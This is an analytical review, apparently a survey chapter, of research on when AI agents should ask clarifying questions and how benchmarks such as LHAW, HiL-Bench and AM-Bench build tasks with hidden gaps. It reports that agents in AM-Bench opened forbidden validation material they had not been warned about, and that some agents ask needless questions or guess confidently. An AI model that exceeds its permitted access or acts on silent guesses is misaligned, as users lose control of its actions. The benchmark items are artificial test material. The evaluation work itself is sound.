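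Wang and colleagues estimate these delays by solving the problem exactly for every pair of tasks and adding up the results. If two agents both need the person and have nothing left to do, sharing the person adds the less urgent task's delay cost for the extra wait. This added cost is 2 when the delay cost is 1 per period and the person is free half the time.

In 864 simulated groups of three or four tasks, this method's cost was on average within 0.07% of the optimum. It saved 18% compared with always asking about the most urgent task, and 29% compared with searching once and then asking. Most of these savings come from each agent weighing its own options properly. The method saved only 1.1% on average compared with agents that did this but ignored one another, although in larger simulations this saving rose to 12.1% with 48 tasks.

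A trial with real language-model agents gave a less certain result. In the trial, gpt-6.1-sol carried out purchasing tasks in groups of four, and the method decided when each agent should search or ask. When searching was expensive and the person was free a quarter of the time, coordination saved 11.2% on average, but the standard deviation across the ten groups was 27.2%. It saved nothing when searching was expensive and the person was always free.

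Agents in the model also can't guess. They must find the missing fact themselves or get it from the person, so the results concern when to search and when to ask. An agent that could proceed on a likely guess would demand less of the person but might have to redo the work.

### How an answer loses value during the work

The ask-or-guess rule treats L as fixed, as if the agent always asked before starting. Suppose the agent is 70% sure of its guess and halfway through an hour of work based on it. If the guess is wrong, the first 30 minutes are already lost, and an answer can save only the remaining 30. The question was worth 0.3 × 60 = 18 minutes at the start, but it is now worth 0.3 × 30 = 9 minutes, less than the ten minutes lost by asking.

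Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, express this as a model of commitment. Let C(t) be the share of the agent's actions up to time t that depend on the missing information. Then

value of an answer at time t ≤ value at the start × (1 − C(t))

In the example, C(t) is 0.5 because half of the dependent work is done. The limit assumes that the agent can't recover work it has already committed. The value may fall faster if fitting the answer into existing work takes extra effort.

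How quickly a clarification loses value should depend on what information is missing. Gulati and colleagues expected information about the goal, such as what the agent should deliver, to lose value early because it shapes almost every step. They expected information about inputs, such as where the data is, to stay useful longer because it affects fewer steps and the agent can discover some of it by exploring. They were less sure about constraints (rules and limits), because one learned late might conflict with finished work.

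To test this, they used 84 task variants from LHAW, a benchmark that removes information from existing tasks. They ran each variant with full information from the start, with the missing information never supplied, and with it supplied at 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the average number of actions the same model needed with full information. The missing information arrived as an ordinary user message, such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." The agents couldn't ask questions, so the experiment measures the value of an answer separately from an agent's ability to notice that it needs one.

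The experiment comprised 6,048 runs, with three or four models per task and three attempts in each condition. The tasks come from MCP-Atlas, which tests the use of external tools in short runs of 6 to 20 actions; TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work; and SWE-Bench Pro. The table gives pass@3 and omits background context, which had few tasks. The number in brackets is the number of task-model combinations in each row when an answer is injected.

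| Missing information | No answer | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Full information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal (18) | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| MCP-Atlas, input (28) | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| MCP-Atlas, constraint (23) | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| TheAgentCompany, goal (65) | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
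| TheAgentCompany, input (50) | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| TheAgentCompany, constraint (15) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, goal (21) | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, input (24) | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, constraint (31) | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.81 |

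The first row is the clearest evidence that timing matters. An answer about the goal at 10% of the run is almost as good as having it from the start, and by 70% it no longer helps. In one of these tasks, the user wants data in a format suitable for a spreadsheet, meaning CSV, and the models produce JSON unless told otherwise. An answer at 10% prevents the mistake. At 50%, two of the three models have to throw away three to five actions, and at 90% all of them have finished in the wrong format. (An agent might also have guessed CSV from the word "spreadsheet".)

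In the table, answers to questions about the goal still help when they arrive 30% of the way through the run. They raise pass@3 from 0.40 to 0.50, a quarter of the improvement that full information gives. Gulati and colleagues also found a statistically significant benefit at 30% for tasks that usually fail without the missing information. The abstract therefore overstates the decline when it says that these answers lose nearly all their value after 10% of the run.

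The abstract also gives a cutoff of roughly 50% of the run for input answers, as evidence that they stay useful longer than goal answers. On MCP-Atlas, an input answer at 30% or 50% of the run raises pass@3 only from 0.33 to 0.36, about an eighth of the possible improvement. Goal answers help at least as much at both points. The fall from 0.46 to 0.25 for input answers is flatter than the fall for goal answers partly because input answers help less when given early.

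Results on SWE-Bench Pro contradict the claim that any answer after the middle of the run leaves the agent worse off than no answer. A constraint supplied 90% of the way through gives a score of 0.68, compared with 0.56 with no answer, and late answers about goals and inputs also help. One possible reason is that an agent can rewrite its code, so its earlier actions commit it less than assumed in the model. But some of these tasks take only one action when the agent has full information, so all five injections arrive at that first action. The late scores on SWE-Bench Pro may therefore be too high.

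The best support for the claim is the input row of MCP-Atlas, where the success rate is 0.25 with the last answer and 0.33 with no answer. With 28 combinations, 0.25 is seven successes, and two or three more would close the gap, so the result may be chance. If it is real, it departs from the theory, in which a decision-maker can ignore unhelpful information. A language model might not be able to. In one office task, agents learned halfway through that all figures in a budget report should be in thousands. They sometimes introduced rounding errors when they tried to convert what they had already written, which lowered their partial scores.

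Other rows show little about timing. On MCP-Atlas, knowing the constraints doesn't help even from the start, so there is no benefit for a delay to reduce. TheAgentCompany's tasks are so hard that agents pass at most 29% of them with full information. Gulati and colleagues argue that the timing effects come mostly from the tasks, because different models' scores on this benchmark correlate strongly (0.78 to 0.87). But if the models passed the same easy tasks and failed the same hard ones, their scores would correlate strongly even if timing made no difference.

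Late answers also waste work. On TheAgentCompany, none of the actions taken before the answer are missing from the full-information run when the answer comes 10% of the way through, but 21.7% are when it comes at 90%. On MCP-Atlas, the share rises from 38.4% to 52.9%. These figures are upper limits on wasted work, since an agent that searches several tables for customer records may learn something useful from the search.

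Even so, an agent has a reason not to ask at the very first step, because it may not yet have seen a file that answers the question. The experiment doesn't capture this, because the injected answer takes up nobody's time and always supplies information the agent was missing. A designer who wants to reward good timing would have to allow for a short search before the question, and then count the work the agent builds on a guess.

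### When models chose to ask

Gulati and colleagues also ran 300 sessions on TheAgentCompany in which the models could decide when to ask. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its 100 sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average at the halfway point, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. All three models date from 2025, so these results are for an older generation.

The prompt in these sessions said that the task might be missing critical information and told the models to use the question tool for any missing details, so the sessions didn't test whether models ask without encouragement. GPT-5.2 and Claude might have asked less often under an ordinary prompt, and Gemini's lack of questions is more striking given the instruction to ask.

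Gulati and colleagues conclude that the models ask about goals too late. But the evidence that questions about goals must come early is mainly from MCP-Atlas, and the sessions showing when the models asked used TheAgentCompany, where answers about goals didn't improve the results at any point. These sessions therefore can't show that asking earlier would have helped.

Claude completed 11% of its sessions and GPT-5.2 only 3%, even though GPT-5.2 asked questions more often. Gulati and colleagues hypothesize that the quality of the questions matters more than their number. Their setup makes this hard to test, because the simulated user supplied the missing information whenever a model asked. Claude's questions were actually vaguer than GPT-5.2's. For example, Claude asked what format the user would like, while GPT-5.2 asked whether to use the first quarter of the fiscal or the calendar year.

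## Creating gaps that change the outcome

A gap can test an agent's judgment only if how the agent fills it affects the result. If the agent passes whichever value it picks, or fails even with the right one, the designer can't tell whether it should have asked.

Designers usually remove information from complete tasks in existing benchmarks, because the originals come with correct answers to grade against, which vague requests from real users rarely have. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) avoids GitHub issues that were vague to begin with, because nobody had verified a complete version of them. Without one, if an agent did better after asking a question, researchers could not tell whether the missing details were the reason.

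A program can take the information away, or experts can rewrite the task by hand.

### Removing information automatically

*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to find information that can be removed from a complete request. The model picks out the separate pieces of information, called segments, and labels each one as goal, constraint, input or context. In a payroll task, for example, the name of the spreadsheet to create belongs to the goal, and the attendance file is an input. A rounding rule would be a constraint, and the company's definition of overtime would be context.

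The model also gives each segment two scores of 0, 0.5 or 1. Criticality is how badly the task goes wrong if the agent uses the wrong value. Guessability is how easily the agent could recover the right value without being told. The program then ranks the segments by

priority = criticality × (1 − guessability)

The spreadsheet's name scores 1 for criticality and 0 for guessability, so its priority is 1. The attendance file is just as critical, but the agent might find it by listing the folder, so its guessability is 0.5 and its priority drops to 0.5. A universal default has a guessability of 1 and a priority of 0, however critical it is. The formula resembles the expected loss from guessing, (1 − p) × L, with criticality replacing the loss L and guessability replacing p, the probability of guessing correctly.

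Next, the model deletes one or more of the segments from the request, or replaces them with vague wording ("vaguify") or a generic phrase ("genericize"). Pu and colleagues illustrate this with a request to format a spreadsheet.

| Version | Header color | Alignment of the values |
|---|---|---|
| Original | sky blue (#87CEEB) | horizontally centered in their cells |
| Delete | no color given | "in their cells" |
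| Vaguify | "a specific shade of blue" | "centered in their cells" |
| Genericize | "an appropriate color" | "suitably aligned" |

These versions don't all call for the same response. "A specific shade of blue" implies that the user has a shade in mind, so the agent has a reason to ask. "An appropriate color" could mean the user is leaving the choice to the agent. The deletion leaves an instruction to make sure that all cell values are in their cells. Nobody would write that, and the odd wording may alert an agent that would have missed a more natural gap.

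Another example shows how hard it is to remove information from a request completely. In the original payroll request, the agent has to use the attendance and salary files to calculate each employee's total earnings. The shortened version leaves out the calculation but still requires a spreadsheet with the columns "Name" and "Total Earnings". LHAW lists "What calculation should I perform with the attendance and salary data?" as the expected question, but an agent can probably infer the calculation from the column title.

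### Sorting the results by running agents

The priority scores are only predictions, so Pu and colleagues test each shortened request by running an agent on it, three times in the released data. They record whether each run succeeds and which of the task's checkpoints (intermediate goals) it passes. The pattern of passed and failed checkpoints is the run's final state. They then sort the requests into four classes:

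- *Outcome-critical*: every run fails.
- *Divergent*: at least one run succeeds, and the runs end in different states.
- *Benign*: at least one run succeeds, and all runs end in the same state, which means that they all succeed.
- *New task*: every run fails, and all runs end in the same state.

As printed, the definitions overlap, because every new task also counts as outcome-critical. The new-task class is meant for cases such as "find all users between 18 and 34" being shortened to "find all users". An agent that returns the full list fails the original check every time, even though it did exactly what it was asked and had nothing to clarify.

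Identical failures can also come from a bad guess that the agent makes every time, such as always producing JSON for a user who wants CSV. The agent should ask in that situation, but the final states look the same as in the first case. Pu and colleagues therefore use a language model as a judge, which reads the shortened request and the agents' final answers but not the original request. It decides whether all the runs reached the same answer and whether that answer completes the task as written. If the agent had to assume anything that the request doesn't state, the judge should answer no. In practice, a request is outcome-critical if every run fails and the judge doesn't consider it a new task.

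This works well for the list of users. It is less clear what the judge should do with "an appropriate color", since any color completes the task as written.

Pu and colleagues compared the three ways of removing information on tasks from TheAgentCompany, using Gemini 3 Flash as the agent.

| Method | Outcome-critical | Divergent | Benign | New task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 146 | 54 | 15 | 18 |
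| Vaguify | 173 | 39 | 5 | 12 |
| Genericize | 151 | 54 | 10 | 18 |

Vague wording made about 76% of the requests outcome-critical, compared with 63% for deletion. Pu and colleagues suggest that vague references lead agents to make wrong assumptions confidently, while missing information may be easier to notice. They still used deletion for the released benchmark, removing one or two segments from each request. The benchmark contains 285 variants, of which 121 are outcome-critical, 94 divergent and 70 benign.

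### What the labels can get wrong

A variant of a task that is too hard can be labeled outcome-critical even if the missing information doesn't matter. For 4 of the 13 tasks that Pu and colleagues took from TheAgentCompany, none of three reference models fully solved the task even with complete instructions. Models were therefore likely to fail every variant of those tasks, whatever information was removed. On the tasks behind the released outcome-critical variants from TheAgentCompany, the five models they tested had pass rates of only 45–63% with full information. The labels are more convincing on MCP-Atlas, where the equivalent pass rates were 87–100%.

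Three runs is also a very small sample. Suppose the removed text was irrelevant, and the agent succeeds 70% of the time with or without it. All three runs will succeed about 34% of the time (0.7³), and all three will fail about 3% of the time. The other 63% of the time the results will be mixed, so the variant will usually count as divergent even though its gap makes no difference. An agent that guesses right 20% of the time will fail all three runs about half the time (0.8³ = 51%), which makes a guessable gap look outcome-critical.

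The label also depends partly on which agent did the runs. GPT-5.2 solved none of the 31 outcome-critical variants from SWE-Bench Pro without asking, and it solved every divergent and benign variant. The definitions would produce this pattern if the labels came from GPT-5.2's own runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 45% of the same outcome-critical variants without the missing information. A designer who wants the label to hold for other models therefore has to run several of them.

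### Writing gaps by hand

Deleting text can make a request incomplete, but it doesn't normally create contradictions. Pu and colleagues' study excludes contradictions and requests with several valid readings. HiL-Bench includes both because human annotators create its gaps. The annotators, who have expertise in programming or data analysis, rewrite the request of a complete task and may also change the code or database around it.

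HiL-Bench calls each of these gaps a blocker, which the agent must resolve to pass the task. A registry records what is missing and the exact answer for every blocker. Each task contains three to five blockers. The mix of missing, ambiguous and contradictory information differs between the benchmark's two halves, with contradictions making up 31% of blockers in the programming tasks and 13% in the database tasks.

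Scale AI rejects a blocker that fails any one of seven criteria.

*Realism* means that the gap could plausibly come up at work. A task fails this criterion if it arbitrarily renames functions in a programming language's standard library. Annotators can't leave placeholders such as "TODO" in the text, because the request has to read like something a colleague would send.

*Non-contrived* blockers arise from the existing task. For example, an analyst asked to count quick pit stops needs to know what "quick" means. A hidden rule that the count excludes red cars would be contrived, because no reasonable analyst would think to ask about it.

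*Criticality* means that work done without the answer would be wrong or unusable. The pit-stop cutoff is critical because it changes the count, but whether to include a warning emoji in an error message is not, because the user could accept the work and fix the message later.

*Objectivity* requires a single exact answer, such as "Use |via| with no spaces". An answer like "Use an appropriate separator" fails because the agent would have to ask again or guess.

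The *vast search space* criterion requires a gap to have too many possible answers for an agent to find the right one by guessing or trial and error. A particular color code or a timeout in milliseconds meets it, but a common default such as port 8080 does not. The criterion is weaker for ambiguous and contradictory blockers, which only need several plausible readings and no basis for choosing between them.

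*No contamination* means the answer exists only in the registry. The pit-stop cutoff would fail this requirement if a business note defined it or a database column already marked the quick stops. In the programming tasks, Scale AI also collapses the project's change history, where an agent might otherwise find the answer.

*Independence* means that the answer to one blocker doesn't reveal the answer to another. If a request defines neither "quick" nor "slow" pit stops, and every stop that isn't quick is slow, one answer would settle both, so they would have to count as a single blocker.

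Independent auditors then review each task against these criteria in five or six rounds, and the annotators revise or discard tasks that fail. An automated pipeline also checks the grading. For example, the reference solution to a programming task must pass the tests, and the reference query for a database task must return at least one row. If the reference query returned no rows, any wrong query that also returned none would count as correct.

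Some published examples still fit the criteria poorly. In one database task, seven rating columns have similar labels, and the request doesn't specify which one is the "overall" rating. Scale AI classifies this as missing information, a category in which the range of possible values is supposed to be prohibitively large. But an agent picking a column at random would be right one time in seven, and would be right at least once in three runs 37% of the time.

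### Two checks on every task

Expert review can't establish how agents will actually behave, so HiL-Bench also requires each task to pass two automated checks.

The necessity check uses a no-question condition, in which the agent gets the task with its gaps but cannot ask about them. The reference models must pass no more than 5% of the time, because a higher pass rate would mean they can get around the blockers.

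The sufficiency check gives the agent all the registered answers at the start, which is called the full-information condition. At least one model's pass rate must approach 90%. If none does, the task may be too hard, or the registered answers may not be enough to complete it.

The two checks together show that the agent's failures come from the missing information. With only one check, an impossible task or a task whose gap doesn't affect the outcome could be accepted.

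The programming tasks meet the second check less well than the database tasks. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the benchmark, gives a pass@3 of 80–90% with full information. The original database results fit this figure, with the four models passing 86–91%. On the programming tasks, three of the four passed less than 70%, and the best passed 84.7%. Scale AI allows some leniency for the models' limited abilities, but a failed programming task is therefore weaker evidence of a missed question.

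The necessity check also applies to whole tasks rather than single blockers. If a task has four independent blockers with three equally likely readings each, an agent that guesses gets all four right in about 1% of runs. The task passes easily, even though the agent has a one-in-three chance on each blocker. A task with one unguessable blocker and three that have obvious defaults would also pass.

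This affects scores that count blockers, because an agent that sensibly used the three defaults and asked about the fourth gap would get credit for finding only a quarter of the blockers. The written criteria are supposed to prevent such cases, but the pass rate can't confirm that they did. To test a blocker separately, a designer could supply every answer except that one and run the task without letting the agent ask questions. HiL-Bench would need such a test for each of its 1,131 blockers, with enough runs to distinguish rare success from no success.

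### What the exclusion of guessable gaps leaves out

Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) motivate *HiL-Bench* with the problem of lucky guesses. The benchmark selects tasks on which guesses almost never succeed, rather than detecting lucky guesses.

That makes the scores much easier to interpret, because an agent that passes has almost certainly asked. The designer doesn't have to inspect each run to find out where a value came from.

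As a result, HiL-Bench leaves out a common situation, in which the gap has a default that is probably right. Every registered gap in its tasks calls for a question, so the tasks can't test whether an agent can weigh the damage from a wrong guess against the trouble of asking. An agent that asks about every undefined term might do just as well as one that can.

HiL-Bench penalizes irrelevant questions, but each of its tasks contains at least three blockers, so asking no questions is never the right choice. An agent could learn to expect gaps in every request and still score well, then interrupt users whose requests are complete.

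LHAW's benign variants can serve as control tasks, on which asking is a mistake. One variant removes the position from a request for a job description for a new graduate software engineer. The expected question is what type of job description to write, but every run passed without the agent asking, presumably because the rest of the request or the files made the position clear.

A designer still has to check why the agents succeeded. If they found the position in a file, asking about it would have wasted the user's time. If they all guessed software engineer because software jobs are common in benchmarks, they would write the wrong job description for someone hiring an accountant. All three runs succeed in either case, but the task is a sound control only if the agents found the position in a file.

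The divergent variants most resemble the situation HiL-Bench excludes, because the agent sometimes gets them right without asking. They are also the hardest to grade. To decide whether a question was worth asking, the designer needs to know the agent's chance of guessing right. Estimating a chance near 50% to within ten percentage points takes about 100 runs, so three runs can only sort the variants roughly. The designer would also have to specify how bad a wrong result is compared with interrupting the user, which LHAW leaves for future work.

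### Matched versions of the same task

In *AM-BENCH*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) build seven versions of each of 48 tasks so that they can compare different gaps in the same work. The tasks come from Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests long command-line jobs, and Harness-Bench, which compares models in different harnesses. One version is complete. In each of the other six, the goal, the context or the constraints are either ambiguous or missing. GPT-5.6 Sol drafted these six from written instructions, and Huang and colleagues reviewed them. The same checks grade all seven versions.

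AM-Bench's labels differ from LHAW's. Its "context" label includes the data source, which would be an input in LHAW, and its "constraints" are mainly rules about what the agent may do or open.

In one task, the complete request is to count the lines in a file and submit the number. The version with an ambiguous goal asks for "a suitable summary" of the file. The version with a missing goal gives the file's location and some restrictions but doesn't ask for anything. A user might send the ambiguous version, but the version with no goal would probably fail HiL-Bench's realism criterion. It also tests little, since any attentive agent would notice that the request doesn't contain a task.

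Comparing versions works best if only one thing changes between them. Huang and colleagues instruct the drafting model to check the request against the names, descriptions and outputs of the tools, so that no tool reveals what the request leaves out. This is difficult to do thoroughly. In a sales-report task, the version with missing context no longer identifies the authoritative data, but the tool that reads it is still called task_read_primary_data. Agents also completed 13.8% of the runs in which the goal was missing, so some tasks probably still contained enough clues to infer it.

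A meeting-scheduling task has a more serious problem. The complete request forbids the agent from opening protected profiles and validation packets. The version with missing constraints drops this rule, removes the warnings from the tool descriptions and tells the agent to use any readiness or validation material that seems useful. The grading still enforces the original rule, so to pass, the agent would have to suspect that the user's explicit suggestion breaks an unstated rule.

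Across all 48 tasks, agents finished the work in 77.5% of the runs with missing constraints, and none of these runs passed. This shows that agents will break rules they haven't been given, but it is poor evidence that they should have asked, because the instructions gave them so little reason to. The ambiguous version is fairer because it still forbids opening secret material but doesn't make clear whether the profile counts as secret.

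### Turning detailed issues into vague ones

Ambig-SWE makes a whole request vague instead of removing chosen facts. Vijayvargiya and colleagues had GPT-4o summarize the 500 issues in SWE-Bench Verified, telling it to convey the general problem but keep each summary too abstract for a coding agent to solve. On average, a summary keeps about 18% of the original issue's words and about 9% of its named entities.

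The summaries are vaguer than most of the vague issues that people write. Vijayvargiya and colleagues compared the two and found that people's issues more often contained code, error messages and steps to reproduce the fault. Some of these issues had as little detail as the summaries, such as a two-sentence request for a mathematics library to print a certain type of function as plain text.

A summary can also keep a detail that helps an agent locate the fault. In one issue, code that copies documentation between parts of a program skips a kind of attribute called a property. The summary leaves out the file and the function but still includes the cause, which is that the code relies on a check that misses properties. An agent can search the project for that check.

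Agents solved some of the vague versions without asking. Vijayvargiya and colleagues attribute this to exploration, prior knowledge and possibly leaked training data. They didn't filter out these tasks, so a pass doesn't imply that the agent got the missing details from the user.

The complete condition includes the original issue and hints from the developers' discussion. The difference in pass rates between the complete and vague conditions therefore measures the effect of losing both, rather than the effect of shortening the issue alone.

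Summarizing takes little effort and works on any issue, but it doesn't identify the gaps that matter. Vijayvargiya and colleagues had a language model list the differences between each issue and its summary afterwards. Such a list can mix an error message the agent could reproduce in one step with a design decision only the user could make. This method is adequate for measuring whether conversation helps overall, but not for grading a particular question.

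### A checklist of construction faults

Designers can find many of these faults by comparing runs with full information, runs with gaps but no way to ask, and runs with gaps and someone to answer the agent's questions.

Pass rates alone don't always show why runs fail. When every run fails in the same way, the agents may have completed a different but valid task, broken a rule that nothing hinted at, or shared a wrong assumption. Only the last case is a good test of whether agents ask when they should. To tell these apart, someone has to read the request as the agent received it and decide whether a careful person would have seen a reason to ask.

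| Fault | How it shows in the data |
|---|---|
| The original task is too hard | Agents often fail with full information as well. |
| The recorded answer is wrong, or the designer removed something else too | Agents pass the original task but fail the version with gaps, even with every recorded answer. |
| The agent can guess the value | Agents with no way to ask sometimes pass, and nothing they opened contains the value. |
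| The materials still contain the answer or a clue | Agents with no way to ask pass mainly when they have opened a particular file or used a particular tool. |
| The gap doesn't matter | Runs that use different values all pass. |
| The shortened request is a valid new task | All runs fail with the same result, and readers of the shortened request find nothing missing. |
| The grading enforces a rule that nothing hints at | Most runs finish the work, almost none pass, and agents rarely ask. |
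| One answer settles two gaps | Agents pass without asking about one of them. |
| The edit leaves an obvious hole | Agents ask about it at once, but ask less often when a naturally worded request lacks the same fact. |
| The grading accepts wrong work | Runs with plainly wrong results pass, such as a query that returns nothing. |
| The label rests on too few runs or one model | The label changes when the designer repeats the runs or tries another model. |

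## Making gaps appear only during the work

A gap can have none of these faults and still be too easy to notice. One HiL-Bench request asks for patients who are both middle-aged and geriatric. An agent can spot this conflict before opening any tables, so the gap mostly tests whether the agent reads the request carefully.

If every gap in a task is visible in the request, the agent can ask all its questions at the start and then work from complete instructions. A developer could produce the same behavior with a fixed rule to ask questions before starting, and the agent would never have to notice a problem while working.

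Asking first is often right with a real user, because one batch of questions interrupts them only once and comes before the agent has built anything on a guess. But asking first works only for gaps the agent can see at the start.

### Progressive discovery

Scale AI designed HiL-Bench to include gaps that become apparent only as the agent explores and works, not when it reads the request. It calls this design progressive discovery.

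In the pit-stop task, for example, the agent first inspects the tables and finds durations but no cutoff for a quick stop. It checks the business notes, asks for the cutoff, uses the answer in its query and continues until it reaches the next gap. At each gap, it could assume a value instead of asking.

A run can go wrong at any of these steps. The agent may never open the table that reveals the gap. It may see the durations and pick a cutoff without noticing that it has made a choice, or ask before checking the notes. It may get the answer and then leave it out of the query. Evaluators need a record of the run, not just a pass rate, to tell these failures apart.

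Whether an agent encounters a later gap can also depend on its earlier choices. If it picks the wrong table, it may never see the ambiguous columns in the right one. HiL-Bench's blockers have independent answers, but an agent's chance of meeting one can depend on how it handled the one before. One early mistake may therefore cause an agent to miss several blockers in a run.

### Where the gaps go

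In the database tasks, annotators can put a gap in the question, the schema descriptions (which explain the tables and columns), the business notes or the data itself. Often the gap is a mismatch between two of these. For example, a question about "overcrowded" schools looks ordinary until the agent finds that neither the schema descriptions nor the notes define the word.

In the programming tasks, gaps lie in the problem statement or the codebase. One task requires the program to record metrics after a scan, but doesn't specify whether to include counts from the database or only the scan's own counters. An agent will probably notice the choice only when it finds both sets of counts in the code.

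Other gaps in HiL-Bench's published examples are visible from the start, so not every gap depends on progressive discovery. In one, the problem statement the agent receives first requires the program to show only the strongest confidence level for each software vulnerability, but also to preserve every applicable level.

According to Scale AI, agents recognize gaps more easily while exploring a database than while exploring code. Thresholds and column meanings are specific to a business, so an agent has less reason to assume it knows them. Programming tasks rely more on general engineering patterns, which make an agent more confident in a default.

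### Keeping the answers out of reach

Progressive discovery encourages the agent to search, so a designer has to make sure it can't find the answers by accident. In a software project, the obvious place to look is the commit history, which records every past change. If an annotator deletes a value from the code, the history may still contain the earlier version, and the deletion may appear as the latest change. Scale AI therefore collapses the history into a single commit.

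HiL-Bench's ban on placeholders such as "TODO" also helps here, since they would show the agent where the gap is.

The agent can't open the registry that holds the answers, and the registry's description of each gap omits the answer. In AM-Bench, Huang and colleagues similarly keep their change notes outside the agent's workspace.

Database tasks also need a check that the schema descriptions, business notes and data agree with one another except where the annotator wants a conflict. An accidental disagreement would create a gap that isn't in the registry, and an agent that sensibly asked about it would lose points as if the question were needless.

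An agent may also find the missing information outside the task files. The original GitHub issue behind a programming task is public and may still contain what the annotator removed, so a designer should block web access or check that the information isn't online.

The opening prompt can also give agents a reason to look for gaps before they encounter one. Gulati and colleagues, for example, warned their agents that critical information might be missing. HiL-Bench's prompt is less revealing, since it instructs the agent to use ask_human when it encounters information it can't resolve from the environment. But that instruction still reminds the agent that this may happen, so the benchmark doesn't measure whether an agent would think to ask unprompted.

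### Editing the request or the tools as well

LHAW changes only the request, so an agent may recover the missing information by exploring. Pu and colleagues rely on their trial runs to identify the variants where this happens, and they plan to add gaps to the environment itself.

A gap made this way can still appear late. If the request no longer names the attendance file, the agent may not notice the gap until it opens the folder and finds several files that could fit. But the designer hasn't controlled what is in the folder, so another variant may have only one such file and no real gap.

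When the model that picks out removable facts in LHAW has a record of a successful run, it notes how far into the run the agent first used each fact. In one example, the agent first needed the attendance file 15% of the way through. A designer could use this to choose facts that matter late, though it may still be obvious from the request that such a fact is missing.

AM-Bench changes the request, the tool descriptions and what the tools return. In its sales-report task, the complete version describes one tool as reading "the authoritative source data". The versions with unclear context describe the same tool as inspecting "the available task data", alongside tools for adjacent and archived data. In the scheduling task with ambiguous constraints, the tool description drops its warning to avoid the validation packet and presents the packet as something used to complete the final submission.

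These edits may create a gap that the agent can see before its first action, because a harness usually gives the model its tool descriptions, including any vague ones, along with the request. Only a tool's output necessarily stays hidden until the agent calls the tool.

AM-Bench also provides no answers to the agents' questions, so it can measure whether an agent asks, but not whether it would use the answer and continue to the next gap.

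### An example task from start to finish

This invented task is loosely based on HiL-Bench's examples about schools. The designer starts with a complete request and a correct query. The query lists schools, including charter schools, that are above 115% of capacity and have a summary rating of at least 4, and it gives each school's October enrollment.

The designer then rewrites the request:

*Following the district's reporting policy, list the overcrowded schools with an overall rating of at least 4, charter schools included, and give the enrollment of each.*

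The database has a table of schools and a table of ratings. The agent can also search the business notes, which include the reporting policy. The designer creates a conflict by adding a policy rule that excludes charter schools from district lists. The registry holds three answers: overcrowded means above 115% of capacity, the overall rating is the summary rating, and this list is an exception to the rule on charter schools.

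The designer also has to make sure each wrong choice changes the result. The data must include some otherwise eligible schools between 100% and 115% of capacity, some with one rating above 4 and the other below 4, and at least one eligible charter school.

| When | What the agent sees | A good response |
|---|---|---|
| It inspects the schools table | A column gives each school's enrollment as a percentage of capacity, but nothing marks a school as overcrowded. The notes have no definition either. | "At what percentage of capacity does a school count as overcrowded?" |
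| It inspects the ratings table | Two columns, composite_rating and summary_rating, use the same scale and have nearly identical descriptions. Their values differ for many schools. | "Which column should I use as the overall rating, composite_rating or summary_rating?" |
| It opens the reporting policy | The policy excludes charter schools, but the request is to follow the policy and include them. | "The reporting policy excludes charter schools, but you asked me to include them. Should they be in this list?" |
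| It chooses an enrollment column | The schools table has one column for October and one for the current month. The policy requires the October count. | No question. The agent uses the October column. |

Each question is about one gap and includes what the agent has learned. The user can answer the second question by naming a column. If the agent instead asked something like "Can you clarify the requirements?", the user would have to open the database and work out what the problem is.

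An agent that doesn't ask about overcrowding will probably choose 100%, since a school is full at that point. Its query will run, but the list will include schools the user doesn't want. The agent has an even chance of guessing right on the ratings, so a correct column is weak evidence of good judgment.

Some of the gaps are easier to spot than others. A careful reader could ask what "overcrowded" means before opening the database, although a column in the table might settle it. No reader could discover the conflict over charter schools or the choice between rating columns from the request alone.

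After the third answer, the agent has all the information it needs and writes the query with the 115% cutoff, the summary rating, the charter schools and the October enrollment. The benchmark then compares the result with that of the original query.

### Does the agent have to explore?

Scale AI tested its design by giving Claude Opus 4.6 the database questions and the ask_human tool but no way to inspect the schema, read the business notes or run queries. The model's blocker recall, the share of blockers its questions resolved, fell from 61% to 11%. Recall fell least for contradictions, which often appear in the request itself.

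Contradictions make up only 13% of the blockers in the database tasks, so they can account for at most about 13 points of the 50-point fall in recall. Most of the fall must come from missing and ambiguous information.

The result is good evidence that this model didn't find most gaps just by reading, but weaker evidence that the gaps couldn't be found that way, because removing the tools changes more than what the agent can see. Without the schema, the agent can't name the columns it is unsure about, and it may use its questions to ask which tables exist. Without the notes, it can't tell whether "overcrowded" is defined, and it may assume so. Without the tools it also can't do the task, so it may give up early. Recall alone doesn't show whether the agent asked very little or asked about the wrong things.

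The experiment also measured which gaps Claude chose to ask about, and Claude may have been able to find more. An agent told to list every undefined term in the request might well have asked about "overcrowded".

Other models may behave differently. In HiL-Dynamics, Trinh and colleagues found that GPT models tended to ask early in the original harness, while Claude models explored more before asking. A model that asks early might lose less when it can't explore.

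The programming tasks might also give a different result. Contradictions are more common there, so an agent that read only the problem statement might find a larger share of the gaps.

### A stricter check for each gap

A designer could test each gap separately, starting with a reading test. Several models would receive only the request and be asked to list everything they would need to know before doing the work. If most of them list a particular gap, the designer should classify it as visible at the start. Because the models were asked to look for missing information, a gap they still miss is probably well hidden.

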